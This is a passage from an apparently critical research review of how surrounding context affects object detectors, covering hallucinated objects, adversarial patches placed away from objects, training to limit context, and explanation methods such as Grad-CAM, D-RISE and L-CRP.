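Son and colleagues also tested a two-stage detector trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of city street photographs. Setting the features of the road to zero in an early layer harmed detection much more than doing the same to the sky, particularly for small vehicles. They conclude that the detector associates vehicles with roads. However, roads touch vehicles and the sky usually does not, so blank road features might do more harm even without a learned association. The dependence on background also varies between datasets. In Virtual KITTI, a synthetic driving dataset, removing any one kind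 of background changed the detection of at most about 3 per cent of cars.

In a later experiment, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) replaced the whole background of Cityscapes photographs by cutting out the labelled objects and blending them into random backgrounds (*Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*). At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a detector trained on Cityscapes scored 65.4 mAP on the original photographs and 43.1 on the edited ones. The vehicles and people were still in the image, so missing neighbours cannot explain the drop. Some of the drop may come from blending or from new background pixels inside the boxes.

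An unfamiliar setting does not always prevent detection. Borji pasted objects from nine classes into 100 fashion photographs, and Faster R-CNN reached an AP of 84.7 for bears, 54.7 for keyboards and 2.4 for surfboards. The surfboard result is weak evidence of context bias because Borji did not test the same cut-outs in ordinary settings, and he notes that the surfboards seemed a little hard for people too. The bear result is more informative because the detector found most of the bears even though they were out of place in fashion photographs.

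### Objects that are not there

The opposite error occurs when the surroundings lead the detector to report an object that is not visible. Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021) studied this in *Hallucination In Object Detection*, using 10,000 photographs of bicycles, many of them missing a part such as a wheel or saddle. Annotators labelled 22 parts in each photograph and drew a box at the likely position of any part they could not see.

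Three detectors trained only on visible parts also drew boxes where parts were missing. Faster R-CNN did so for 14 per cent of the missing parts, and YOLOv3 and RetinaNet, both one-stage detectors, for about 20 per cent each, counting boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the expected position. For example, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet both drew a box where an absent front wheel should have been.

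These rates may overstate hallucination because "missing" includes parts that are partly or fully covered. Of all the parts in the dataset, 19.5 per cent were absent and 14 per cent were covered, so covered parts made up about 42 per cent of the "missing" ones. In principle, they could fully account for the detection rates of 14 and 20 per cent. If position is ignored, YOLOv3 and RetinaNet reported almost 80 per cent of the "missing" parts, too many for covered parts alone to explain. But this count includes any box with the right label anywhere in the image, such as a back wheel labelled "front wheel".

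It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from context. The bicycles have similar poses and positions, so a detector could learn that a saddle belongs at a certain place in the photograph, rather than above a bicycle frame. Kayhan and colleagues mention both explanations and leave the role of context to future work. Moving the bicycles within the image would help to separate the two explanations.

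Sun and Jacobs (2017), in *Seeing What Is Not There*, deliberately predicted absent objects to find street corners without curb ramps, the slopes that let wheelchair users cross a road. They trained a network on images with a black mask in the centre, which covered a ramp in some images and ordinary street in others. The network had to use the surroundings to tell which was hidden.

A network trained this way can learn to recognise the edges of the mask instead. Sun and Jacobs therefore trained a second version to give similar outputs with and without the mask, so that it would learn to ignore the centre of the image. They then looked for places where this network gave a high score but a separate curb ramp detector found nothing.

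This method scores the surroundings and the object separately. An ordinary detector combines both kinds of evidence in one score, so a high score could mean that the detector found a ramp or only the kind of street corner that usually has one.

### Wrong classes

Surroundings can also change the label a detector gives to an object that is present. The clearest demonstration is Kayhan and van Gemert's toy experiment, in which swapping the items around pullovers and shirts reduced accuracy to zero. A wrong label is harder to attribute to the surroundings in ordinary photographs, because the object itself may resemble the wrong class.

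*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports a related effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers averaged CLIP's predictions over images with the same background but different objects. When the background was railway tracks, CLIP strongly favoured "locomotive" and "bullet train", even when the main object had nothing to do with trains. A detector may be less prone to this error because it has to label one box, whereas CLIP labels the whole image, including the tracks.

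Context seems to cause wrong labels less often than missed objects. When Zlotnikov and colleagues moved one object within its own photograph, four of the five detectors missed it more often. But false positives, which include wrong labels, fell for all five, by an average of 19.8 per cent. Wang and Su also found no relabelled objects among the failures they checked by hand.

### Misplaced boxes

A nearby object might stretch or shift a box, for example if a detector draws one box around a bicycle and its rider. The evidence for this error is weaker. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiments, transplanted objects may have shifted some boxes that they did not cover, but the match score does not distinguish shifted boxes from missing or extra ones.

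Nemes and Jordan found a case where a companion object made detection worse. When they painted over the laptops in grey, YOLOv2's AP for keyboards rose by 9.4 per cent, from 33.8 to about 37.0. They suggest that the detector could not tell whether a keyboard was a separate object or part of a laptop, probably because people had labelled such cases inconsistently. Painting over the laptops may only have removed false "keyboard" detections on them, so the result does not show that laptops displaced the boxes of real keyboards.

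Barnea and Ben-Shahar's results suggest that context could misplace a box indirectly. If the surroundings raise the scores of all the candidate boxes around an object, a badly placed one may score highest, and NMS will then delete the better-placed ones. Barnea and Ben-Shahar did not test this directly.

### Why mAP can hide these errors

Suppose 95 per cent of the chairs in both the training set and the test set stand beside tables, and a detector finds all of these and no others. It will find 95 per cent of the chairs in the test set, but only half the chairs in a building where the other half stand alone.

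Averaging over classes also hides errors. Painting over people cut Faster R-CNN's AP for snowboards by about 20 points, but that loss lowers mAP over 80 classes by only 0.25 points.

AP is also insensitive to false positives with low scores. If a detector finds both dogs in a test set with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and reports a nonexistent third dog at 0.6, AP is still 1, because the false positive ranks below both correct detections. On the bicycles, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet had similar AP, but Faster R-CNN reported 28 per cent of the missing parts and RetinaNet 62 per cent, at an IoU threshold of 0.1.

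That difference may partly reflect how many boxes each detector outputs. On Borji's white backgrounds, RetinaNet produced 1,029,369 boxes and Faster R-CNN 209,094 for the same 36,781 objects. For a factory that uses a detector to check whether a product is complete, the extra boxes matter if their scores pass the reporting threshold.

### Moving a detector to a new place

Context errors can show up when a detector is used on images where the usual associations between objects and their surroundings no longer hold. In Son and colleagues' 2024 study, a detector trained on Cityscapes scored 53.7 mAP for cars, trucks and buses on Cityscapes, 41.1 in the CARLA simulator and 37.8 on Cityscapes photographs with artificial fog. They attribute much of the drop to differences in the background. But fog also obscures the vehicles, and simulated vehicles do not look exactly like real ones, so we can't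 tell from these scores how much of the drop context caused.

To support their explanation, they measured how much the detector's features for cars and for backgrounds differed between Cityscapes and CARLA, using a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy. In the last layer they examined, the distance was 32.4 for backgrounds and 3.3 for cars when they included a wide area around each car, but 0.01 for backgrounds and 1.3 for cars when they included almost no background. The result therefore depends heavily on how much of the surroundings they included, and a difference in features does not prove that this difference caused the detector to miss vehicles.

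The random backgrounds from 2025 provide better evidence because the objects came from the same photographs. Son and colleagues compared an ordinary detector with ALDI++, a domain adaptation method that uses unlabelled images from a new setting to prepare a detector for it. ALDI++ had been trained on foggy images. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Images | Ordinary detector | ALDI++ |
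|---|---|---|
| Clear, original background | 65.4 | 70.1 |
| Clear, random background | 43.1 | 50.7 |
| Foggy, original background | 53.8 | 67.6 |
| Foggy, random background | 26.3 | 38.4 |

Fog lowered the ALDI++ score by only 2.5 points with the original backgrounds, but by 12.3 points with random ones. Much of the method's resistance to fog may therefore depend on familiar street backgrounds. This agrees with the 2024 study, which found stronger associations between objects and backgrounds after training with ALDI++. However, some of the additional loss could come from the unnatural combination of a hazy car and a clear background.

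Son and colleagues propose a remedy called mask pooling, which keeps object and background features separate early in the network. Their modified detector scored 59.8 on clear images with random backgrounds, against 43.1 for the ordinary one. But it is given the objects' true outlines, and therefore their locations, during testing. When the outlines were about 10 per cent too large, its score on the original photographs fell from 73.6 to 65.6, almost the same as the ordinary detector's 65.4.

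Hiding random parts of the training images is more practical because it needs no outlines during testing. In the 2024 study, this raised mAP from 51.2 to 53.6 in fog and from 63.2 to 64.2 in clear conditions, and weakened the associations with the background. Another version, trained without hidden parts, scored only 46.3 in fog, but anyone choosing a detector by its score on familiar images would have picked it because it scored highest in clear conditions, at 65.5.

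A drop in accuracy at a new site does not show that context is the cause, since the camera, the light and the objects may also differ. Editing the original image provides stronger evidence. For example, removing one seal from a photograph sometimes raised the detector's confidence in another seal.

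## Can a patch far from an object hide it, and does limiting context prevent this?

To test how strongly distant pixels can affect a detection, researchers use adversarial patches, which are small patterns that a computer has tuned to make a detector fail. The patterns usually look like noise. Unlike elephants, new backgrounds and odd neighbours, they are very unlikely to occur in a photograph by chance, so the results describe a worst case rather than a typical image.

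### A patch in the corner

In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) pasted patches into the top-left corner of PASCAL VOC photographs and ran YOLOv2 on them. Each patch measured 100 by 100 pixels and covered just under 6 per cent of a 416 by 416 photograph. Each patch had one target class, such as trains, and the team tested it only on photographs in which the patch touched no object of that class.

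With a patch tuned to each photograph, mAP fell from 76.0 to 55.4. AP fell by about 35 points for trains and aeroplanes, but by only 5 for dining tables. A smaller patch of 75 by 75 pixels lowered mAP by only 9 points, and one of 50 by 50 pixels lowered it by only 2. Even when Saha and colleagues made one patch per class and tested it on photographs they had not used to make it, mAP fell from 76.9 to 56.2.

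They also filled the same corner with things they had not tuned. mAP was 76.3 with a plain white square, 76.2 with random noise and 75.9 with an ordinary object that did not belong in the scene. The white square hides the same part of the background as the tuned patch, so hiding that part cannot explain the drop. The square also has sharp edges and the noise has a busy texture, so neither feature is enough to cause the drop, which depends on the tuned patch's particular pattern. The elephant experiments had no such controls.

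The result for ordinary objects can be consistent with those experiments, in which a pasted object often changed other detections, because mAP can stay the same if some detections improve and others get worse. Saha and colleagues also kept every box with a score above 0.005. If a cup's score fell from 0.52 to 0.48, their mAP would hardly change, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 would lose the cup. Their object always sat in the corner, while Wang and Su found that a pasted object did more harm near other objects.

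A patch can also lower AP without hiding anything. If a detector finds two dogs with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 but also labels the patch itself "dog" at 0.95, the precisions at the two dogs are 1/2 and 2/3, and AP falls from 1 to 0.58. This would be a local effect, because the false detection comes from the patch's own pixels. Saha and colleagues therefore removed false positives that overlapped the patch before calculating AP. They kept false positives elsewhere in the image, but any that the patch caused there would also be non-local effects.

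They conclude that the patches exploit the detector's use of context. Interference seems at least as likely to me, because a noise-like pattern has no usual relation to trains. The patches shared across photographs also lowered AP for cats by 36 points, although in earlier tests on other detectors, cat detection depended little on the surroundings. How easily a patch can hide a class is probably a poor guide to how much a detector normally relies on context to find it.

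### Training a detector to use less context

If the patch works because it falls within the detector's receptive field, a detector that cannot use distant pixels should be immune to it. Saha and colleagues tested this by changing the detector instead of the image. The table shows mAP on photographs without a patch and with one patch per class.

| Version of YOLOv2 | No patch | Patch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
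| Ordinary | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| Smaller receptive field | 59.55 | 59.57 | −0.02 |
| Penalty on influence from outside the box | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
| Out-of-context training images | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |
| Training images with patches | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.00 |

The later layers were given 1 by 1 windows to shrink the receptive field. Each unit in these layers takes in only the position directly below it, so the receptive field stops growing. The patch then had no effect on mAP, which is strong evidence that it had worked through the wider windows those layers originally had.

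This version scored 17 points lower on images without a patch. Lost context is one likely reason, but the network is also weaker, because a 1 by 1 window has a ninth of the weights of a 3 by 3 window, and its receptive field may be too small for large objects. AP fell by 34 points for sofas and 33 for trains, but by only about 6 for bottles and cars.

The penalty limits context according to the size of each box. During training, Saha and colleagues measured how strongly each detection's confidence responded to features at every position in the network's 16th layer, and penalised the share of that response that came from outside the box. Accuracy without a patch hardly changed, and the drop in accuracy caused by the patch shrank by nearly half. They made new patches for this detector, so the improvement did not come merely from testing it on patches designed for the ordinary one.

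Some influence may have remained because features inside the box already contain information from the surroundings by the 16th layer, as the cropped features in Faster R-CNN do. A penalty on the pixels themselves should avoid this problem, but it worked less well, with an mAP of 65.8 without a patch and 49.0 with one. Saha and colleagues do not explain why.

The out-of-context images contained labelled objects cut from other photographs and pasted at the same position, so the surroundings no longer predicted the class. The detector trained on them kept its full receptive field, but the patch lowered its score by only 5 points. The difference training made was clearest for aeroplanes. Without a patch, both detectors had an AP between 79 and 80. The patch lowered it by 50 points in the ordinary detector and by 9 in the one trained on out-of-context images.

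How much distant pixels affect a detection therefore depends partly on the training images. This does not prove that the patches exploit learned associations. If the surroundings are useless during training, a detector may learn to ignore distant pixels altogether, which would reduce interference as well as any effect of learned associations.

### Adding a direct connection

In *New Threats against Object Detector with Non-local Block* (2020), Huang, Wang and colleagues tested the reverse by giving a detector an additional route for distant information. They compared Faster R-CNN with and without one non-local block, a layer that updates each position in a convolutional network with a weighted sum of the features at all positions, much as attention does. They made patches for each version and pasted them below the stop signs in 4,073 frames from in-car videos, leaving a gap between sign and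 patch.

With the block, at least one stop sign disappeared in 52.7 per cent of the frames where the detector had originally found one, compared with 7.6 per cent without the block. A different patch made the detector with the block report boats in places that did not touch the patch in 53.5 per cent of frames, although the videos contained no boats. This never happened without the block.

Huang and colleagues then moved the first kind of patch to positions up to 7.5 sign widths away from the sign. With the block, the patch hid the sign more than 30 per cent of the time at most positions. Without the block, it hid the sign more than 10 per cent of the time only when it was very close. This fits Luo and colleagues' findings about effective receptive fields.

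The experiment did not include a plain white patch, so some signs may have disappeared because of a disturbance that any pasted square would cause. But this applies to both versions, so it cannot easily explain the difference between 7.6 and 52.7 per cent.

Printed patches also worked outdoors on the detector with the block. The share of stop signs it found fell from 87.2 to 48.0 per cent according to the paper's text, and from 89.9 to 47.6 per cent according to its table. Huang and colleagues filmed the scenes with and without the patch separately, so differences in light and viewpoint may have contributed to the drop.

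YOLOv2 has no non-local block, yet a patch in the corner cut its mAP by 20 points. One possible reason is that in an image 416 pixels wide, few objects are far from the corner relative to a deep network's receptive field. The video frames were larger, at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels before any resizing.

### Attention under a patch

Lovisotto and colleagues tested four versions of DETR on 100 COCO photographs, with a patch near the top-left corner of each. The patch covered less than 0.64 per cent of the image, and they ignored boxes that lay mostly within it. In the most affected version, mAP fell from 54.4 to 2.1. In the other three, it fell from between 53.0 and 56.7 to between 4.2 and 21.0.

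DETR's encoder receives at least 625 tokens, and the patch changes several of them. To test how much of the harm came from a single token, Lovisotto and colleagues restored the key of the token at the centre of the patch to its value in the unedited photograph. In the most affected version, mAP rose from 2.1 to 48.9. In the other three, it returned to within 1.4 points of its original level. Nearly all the harm therefore passed through one token. This is much better evidence than a picture of attention weights, because the experimenters changed the suspected cause and saw the effect almost disappear.

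They had designed these patches to attract attention. When they tuned patches only to suppress detections, mAP fell to between 17.7 and 34.9, and restoring the same token made little difference. Information from those patches must have reached the detections in other ways too.

Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) note in *Corrupting Attention* that patches aimed at a single token do not transfer to deformable attention, which samples only a few points. They cite a later method that gets around this by using two patches.

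In their own experiments, they changed every pixel of an image by a barely visible amount. mAP fell from 42.1 to 0.97 for DETR, and from 56.8 to 1.4 for DINO, a detector with deformable attention. Random changes of the same size lowered mAP only to 39.9 and 56.2. These results are not evidence of non-local effects, because the changes also affected the pixels inside the boxes. They also don't isolate the effect of attention, because the altered pixels pass through the backbone first. An earlier method that did not target attention had already lowered DETR to 4.1. The results do show that large recent detectors can still fail badly in the worst case. The largest one tested, with over a billion parameters, fell from 62.1 to 11.6.

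### Why random stickers do less harm

Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, report a milder result. They pasted stickers of random size at random positions into 128 COCO photographs. mAP was 54.8 for YOLOv5, 51.2 for DETR and 49.5 for Faster R-CNN, so DETR's global attention did not make it the worst of the three. They give no scores for the same photographs without stickers, so DETR may have started higher than Faster R-CNN. They also write that a sticker touching no object left the other detections unaffected, but they support this with an example rather than a count.

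Random and tuned patterns can have such different effects because a network combines many small influences. Suppose each of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 by 100 patch can raise or lower an object's score by 0.00005, depending on its colour. If every pixel lowers the score, the total is 10,000 × 0.00005 = 0.5, enough to hide most objects. If the colours are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical total is √10,000 × 0.00005 = 0.005. The tuned patch has a hundred times the effect of a random patch of the same size in the same position. Real networks do not simply add up pixels, but something similar probably explains why noise in the corner left YOLOv2's mAP unchanged.

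An ordinary object probably falls between these extremes. The regular patterns in its pixels may sometimes match, by chance, something the detector is sensitive to. That could be why a pasted elephant hides a cup at some positions and not at others, though nobody has tested this.

Wang and Su's inserted objects are a better guide than tuned patches to how often ordinary content disturbs a detector. Tuned patches matter more for security, because an attacker can choose the pattern. Even tuned patches may understate the worst case, since someone may find a stronger one.

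Certified defences try to prove that no patch of a given kind can succeed. *DetectorGuard* (2021) and *ObjectSeeker* (2022) both treat patches over, near and far from an object as separate cases, because not every attacker can put a patch on the object. *DetectorGuard* reports a guarantee against nearby patches for about 60 per cent of dogs in PASCAL VOC. This was one of its better results, and its developers acknowledge that the guaranteed rates were still limited.

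### The price of ignoring context

Huang and colleagues' non-local block raised the share of stop signs that Faster R-CNN found in the unedited video frames from 78.6 to 80.6 per cent. It also made the patches about seven times as likely to hide a sign.

Training on pasted objects involves a similar choice. Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, pasted cut-out objects at random positions into PASCAL VOC training photographs. This did not make their detector more accurate, no matter how they blended the edges. They then trained a separate network to predict which class belonged in a blanked-out box from its surroundings. When they pasted objects only into boxes where this network scored the object's class above 0.8, accuracy improved, at least when they had few labelled photographs.

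Random placement might have failed because of the artificial edges rather than the wrong surroundings. A follow-up, *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), describes a control in which the researchers enlarged objects and blended them back into their own surroundings. This also creates artificial edges but keeps the context, and it improved accuracy, so the wrong surroundings were more likely the problem.

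Saha and colleagues also found that training on out-of-context images lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points. They apparently trained on edited photographs alone, so the proportion of such images may matter. When Zlotnikov and colleagues added only 9 per cent edited images to COCO, YOLO26's AP rose slightly.

Pasting objects out of context weakens the link the detector learns between an object and its usual surroundings, whereas pasting them where Dvornik and colleagues recommend probably strengthens it. Their detector might therefore do better on ordinary photographs and worse on a chair in a football field. They evaluated it on ordinary photographs, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

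The benefit of limiting context depends on how often interference occurs. Suppose a share p of images contain a patch like the ones in the table, and overall mAP is the weighted average of mAP with and without a patch. Ordinary YOLOv2 would then score 76.85 − 20.61p, and the version trained on out-of-context images would score 65.67 − 5.32p, which is higher only if p is above 0.73. The threshold for beating ordinary YOLOv2 is 0.84 for the version with the smaller receptive field and 0.08 for the version with the penalty.

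mAP does not combine in exactly this way, and a missed pedestrian costs more than a missed sofa. Still, removing context wholesale is a bad bargain unless interference is very common, while the penalty costs less than a point of mAP. Its value outside security is unclear because Saha and colleagues did not check whether it also makes a detector less sensitive to ordinary objects elsewhere in the image.

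## How are single detections explained?

To check whether their penalty had made YOLOv2 rely less on context, Saha and colleagues needed heat maps that explained one detection at a time. Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, was unsuitable because it highlighted all three boats in an image when they applied it to the right-most one.

Most explanation methods for detectors adapt a method for classifiers. In their review *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) describe research on explaining detectors as still scarce by comparison, though growing quickly. The methods differ in how they measure influence, which affects whether they can reveal influence from outside the bounding box.

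### Gradients

Grad-CAM starts from a feature map inside the network. The k-th number at every position belongs to channel k, which might respond to fur, for example. For each number, the method computes a gradient, the rate at which the class score y changes when that number changes slightly. It then averages the gradients over all positions to get one weight per channel:

α(k) = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A(i, j, k).

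A(i, j, k) is the value of channel k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. The heat at each position is

G(i, j) = max(0, Σ α(k) × A(i, j, k)),

where the sum runs over the channels. Finally, the method stretches this coarse map to the size of the image.

Suppose a feature map has a single row of five positions and one channel, which responds to fur. The image shows a dog at each end and a furry cushion in the middle, and we want to explain the detection of the left dog.

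| | Left dog | Floor | Cushion | Floor | Right dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the channel | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient of the left dog's score | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × value | 2.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.7 / 5 = 0.14, and Grad-CAM multiplies every value by it. The right dog gets the most heat even though its gradient is zero, so a small change there would not affect the left dog's score. Averaging keeps the information that fur matters but loses where it matters. This can mislead anyone looking for non-local effects, because heat on a second dog across the room looks like evidence that it influenced the detection of the first.

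Saha and colleagues' modified version, DetGrad-CAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient:

D(i, j) = max(0, Σ ∂y/∂A(i, j, k) × A(i, j, k)).

In the last row of the table, the right dog has no heat but the cushion keeps some, so the method can show an influence from outside the box.

In Saha and colleagues' example images, DetGrad-CAM showed less heat outside the box for the detector trained with the penalty than for the ordinary one. But we would expect this even if the detector still used context in other ways, because the penalty directly reduced gradients outside the box and DetGrad-CAM calculates heat from gradients. The smaller drop in accuracy when they added a patch is better evidence that the detector used less context.

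*ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) also multiplies position by position, but first smooths the gradients with a Gaussian blur because raw gradients are noisy. The size of the blur depends on the object's size. ODAM can explain any number that the detector computes for a box, such as its class score or the position of its left edge. In the paper's examples, the maps for the class score highlight the middle of an object, and those for the edges highlight its extent. Computing one map takes about 2 milliseconds.

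For well-detected COCO objects, 73.1 per cent of ODAM's heat fell inside the object's box, compared with 20.7 per cent for Grad-CAM. In a user study with photographs of crowds, participants could tell which person a map referred to 94.0 per cent of the time with ODAM and 14.2 per cent with Grad-CAM.

These results show that ODAM separates objects well, but not that it finds everything that influenced a detection. If a detector used a keyboard to find a mouse, a correct map would have heat on the keyboard, which would lower the percentage inside the mouse's box. Zhao and Chan acknowledge that separating objects perfectly would imply not using context. They also trained a detector to produce more distinct maps for different objects, which raised the percentage inside the box to 79.6 but made the maps slightly less faithful to what affected the score.

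Grad-CAM, DetGrad-CAM and ODAM all compute their heatmaps on a feature map rather than on the original pixels. If features inside a cup's box contain information from an elephant across the room, the elephant's influence appears as heat on the cup.

*ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023) avoids this by following the gradients back to the pixels. It makes 20 copies of an image, each with slight random noise, then calculates the gradients for each copy and averages them. Boxes can shift between copies, so it matches them by IoU so that the average describes a single detection. This gives five maps per detection, one for the class and one for each edge of the box.

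To check the maps, Gwon and Howell divided each object's outline into thirds and tested whether, for example, the map for the left edge overlapped the left third. The overlap was often large, and they attribute some of the low values to maps that picked up features not directly related to the detected class. Such features could be noise or useful context, but both count as failures in this test.

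### Masking with D-RISE

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which hides random parts of an image and checks how well a detection survives. It needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so it also works on detectors whose internals are secret. It has five steps:

1. Describe the detection as a target, consisting of its box, its class and an objectness of 1. Objectness is the probability that the box holds an object of any kind.
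2. Create 5,000 random masks. Each begins as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and each cell has a 50 per cent chance of being visible. Enlarge the grid with soft edges and shift it by a random amount.
3. Apply each mask to the image and run the detector on the result.
4. Compare every candidate from that run with the target. The highest similarity becomes the mask's weight.
5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add up the results to get the heat map.

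The similarity between the target t and a candidate c is

s(t, c) = IoU(t, c) × [P(t) · P(c) / (|P(t)| × |P(c)|)] × O(c).

P is the list of class probabilities, and the target's list has a 1 for its class and 0 for the rest. The middle factor is the cosine similarity of the target's and candidate's lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. O(c) is the candidate's objectness, which D-RISE leaves out for detectors that don't calculate it, such as Faster R-CNN.

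For example, suppose the target is a dog, and a candidate has an IoU of 0.8 with it, probabilities of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", and an objectness of 0.9. The cosine similarity is 0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.89, so the overall similarity is 0.8 × 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.64. Because D-RISE multiplies the three factors, a candidate with the right class in the wrong place scores low, which lets the method distinguish between two dogs in the same image.

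On a V100 graphics processor, 5,000 runs took about 70 seconds with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. The same runs can explain every detection in an image.

D-RISE can show influence from anywhere in the image, whichever route it takes through the network. Suppose an image consists of a sink, a tap and a blank wall. The similarity to the original "sink" detection is 0.9 when the sink and tap are both visible, 0.6 with only the sink, 0.1 with only the tap and 0 with neither. The wall makes no difference. If each of the eight combinations of visible regions occurs once as a mask, weighted by its similarity, the weights of the masks that show the sink add up to 2 × (0.9 + 0.6) = 3.0. The tap's total is 2 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 2.0, and the wall's is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.6.

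The tap correctly gets more heat than the wall, but the wall still gets some even though it has no effect on the detection. Heat outside the box is therefore evidence of context only if it is clearly higher than the heat in irrelevant regions. Such heat in irrelevant regions probably helps to explain why Zhao and Chan found only 17.4 per cent of D-RISE's heat inside the object's box. With a limited number of random masks, chance also makes some irrelevant regions hotter than others.

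### What D-RISE found

The sink and tap are a real example from Petsiuk and colleagues. They averaged the heat maps of all detections in each COCO class and noticed that the area above sinks was unusually hot. COCO's labellers had left taps out of the boxes for sinks, but taps usually appear above sinks, so the detector had learned to use the taps. In one image, ski poles outside the box contributed to a detection of skis.

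D-RISE can also explain a detection the detector never made, since the target can be any box and class. For a backpack the detector had missed, the map highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network had recognised these features and that the failure occurred later, for example in NMS. Alternatively, the detector may have found the backpack only when a mask hid something that had interfered with detecting it.

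One way to explain a wrong label is to compare the map for the predicted label with the map for the correct one. In one image, a television's surroundings had contributed to its label, "microwave". The maps for a predicted box and the true box can be compared in the same way. In another image, this comparison suggested that an umbrella's handle had stretched the predicted box.

Such maps are hard to judge because nobody knows the true cause of the detection. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore planted a known cause by training YOLOv3 on COCO images in which they had put a coloured dot at the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box and the top-right corner of every stop sign's box. On test images without dots, AP fell by 11 per cent for fire hydrants and 13 per cent for stop signs, so the detector relied on the dots.

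They then moved the dot to random positions in the test images. In one case, the detector reported a fire hydrant where there was only background, and D-RISE's map highlighted the dot. In another, it labelled a real hydrant "bottle". The paper's text attributes the second error to the hydrant's top, which resembles a bottle top, but the image caption attributes both errors to the dot.

The false hydrant is good evidence that D-RISE can find a known cause. However, Petsiuk and colleagues do not report how often the map highlighted the dot, and during training the dot was always at the corner of the box. The experiment therefore does not show how well D-RISE would find a cause far from the box.

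### Tracing a detection to concepts

A heat map can show that an area matters without showing what the detector recognised there. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with L-CRP, a method that treats each channel of a network as a concept, such as "spotted skin" or "waves", and estimates how much each concept contributed to a detection.

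L-CRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score of one box and shares it out backwards through the network. If unit j has relevance R(j), each unit i that feeds it receives

R(i ← j) = [z(i, j) / z(j)] × R(j),

where z(i, j) is the contribution of i to j, and z(j) is the sum of all contributions to j. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. Each unit adds up what it receives, and the process continues until it reaches the pixels.

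L-CRP measures a concept's contribution to the detection by adding up the relevance of its channel over all positions. It then locates the concept in the image by repeating the backward pass with relevance flowing through only that channel. A person identifies the concept by looking at the parts of other images where the channel was most relevant.

Pixels outside the box can also receive relevance, and Dreyer and colleagues use this to calculate a concept's context score. For each detection, they divide the concept's positive relevance outside the box by its positive relevance in the whole image, then average these shares over many detections. If the shares for three detections are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the context score is 0.8.

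The score depends on the class as well as the concept. In YOLOv6, one channel responded to a wave-like texture in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. The same channel can therefore respond to the object in one class and to the object's surroundings in another.

To test the context scores, Dreyer and colleagues disturbed the background of 60 detections in eight ways, for example with noise or plain grey, and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. This change correlated with the context score at 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. Measuring only where a channel was active gave lower correlations of 0.71 and 0.66. It also overestimated context, because a channel for giraffe skin, for example, responds to every giraffe in the image, not just the detected one.

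These correlations are encouraging, but both quantities compared use the method's own relevance values. The correlations show that concepts with high context scores are sensitive to the background, but they don't show that the detections are sensitive to it.

Dreyer and colleagues also tested some detections directly. Their maps suggested that YOLOv6 used dogs to detect frisbees, and when they replaced the dog in one image with realistic background, the detector missed the frisbee. This is a non-local effect if the dog was entirely outside the frisbee's box.

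In a broader test, they set the channels for dogs to zero inside the network. The frisbee's logit, which the detector converts into a class score, fell by about 6 per cent in images with a dog and hardly changed in images without one. A 6 per cent drop is small. With the usual conversion, it would lower the score for a logit of 2 from 0.88 to 0.87.

Dreyer and colleagues found that the detector relied on people to detect surfboards more than the reverse. In the training images, 97 per cent of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5 per cent of people appeared with a surfboard. In some images, setting just three background channels to zero made the detector miss the surfboard. Similarly, Nemes and Jordan, who edited images rather than the network, found that painting over people greatly reduced AP for snowboards.

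### Searching for the regions that matter

In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024), Chen, Liang and colleagues found that gradient methods explain the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO poorly. They think this is because the network mixes text and image features. Their method, Visual Precision Search, uses only the detector's outputs.

It divides the image into about 100 regions of similar colour and looks for a small set of regions, S, that is enough to produce the detection and whose removal destroys it. The clue score measures whether S is enough:

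clue(S) = the highest value of IoU × class score when only S is visible.

The IoU is between the target box and each box the detector outputs. The collaboration score measures whether the detection fails without S:

collaboration(S) = 1 − the highest value of IoU × class score when S is hidden.

The search sums the two scores. It starts with the region that has the highest total, then repeatedly adds the region that raises the total most, until it has ranked every region.

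Suppose a detector labels a smudge "mouse", and the image also contains a keyboard and a lamp. IoU × class score is 0.7 when the smudge and keyboard are visible, 0.2 when the smudge is visible without the keyboard, and 0 without the smudge. The lamp has no effect. The totals for single regions are then:

| Region | Clue score | Collaboration score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smudge | 0.2 | 1 − 0 = 1.0 | 1.2 |
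| Keyboard | 0 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lamp | 0 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0.3 |

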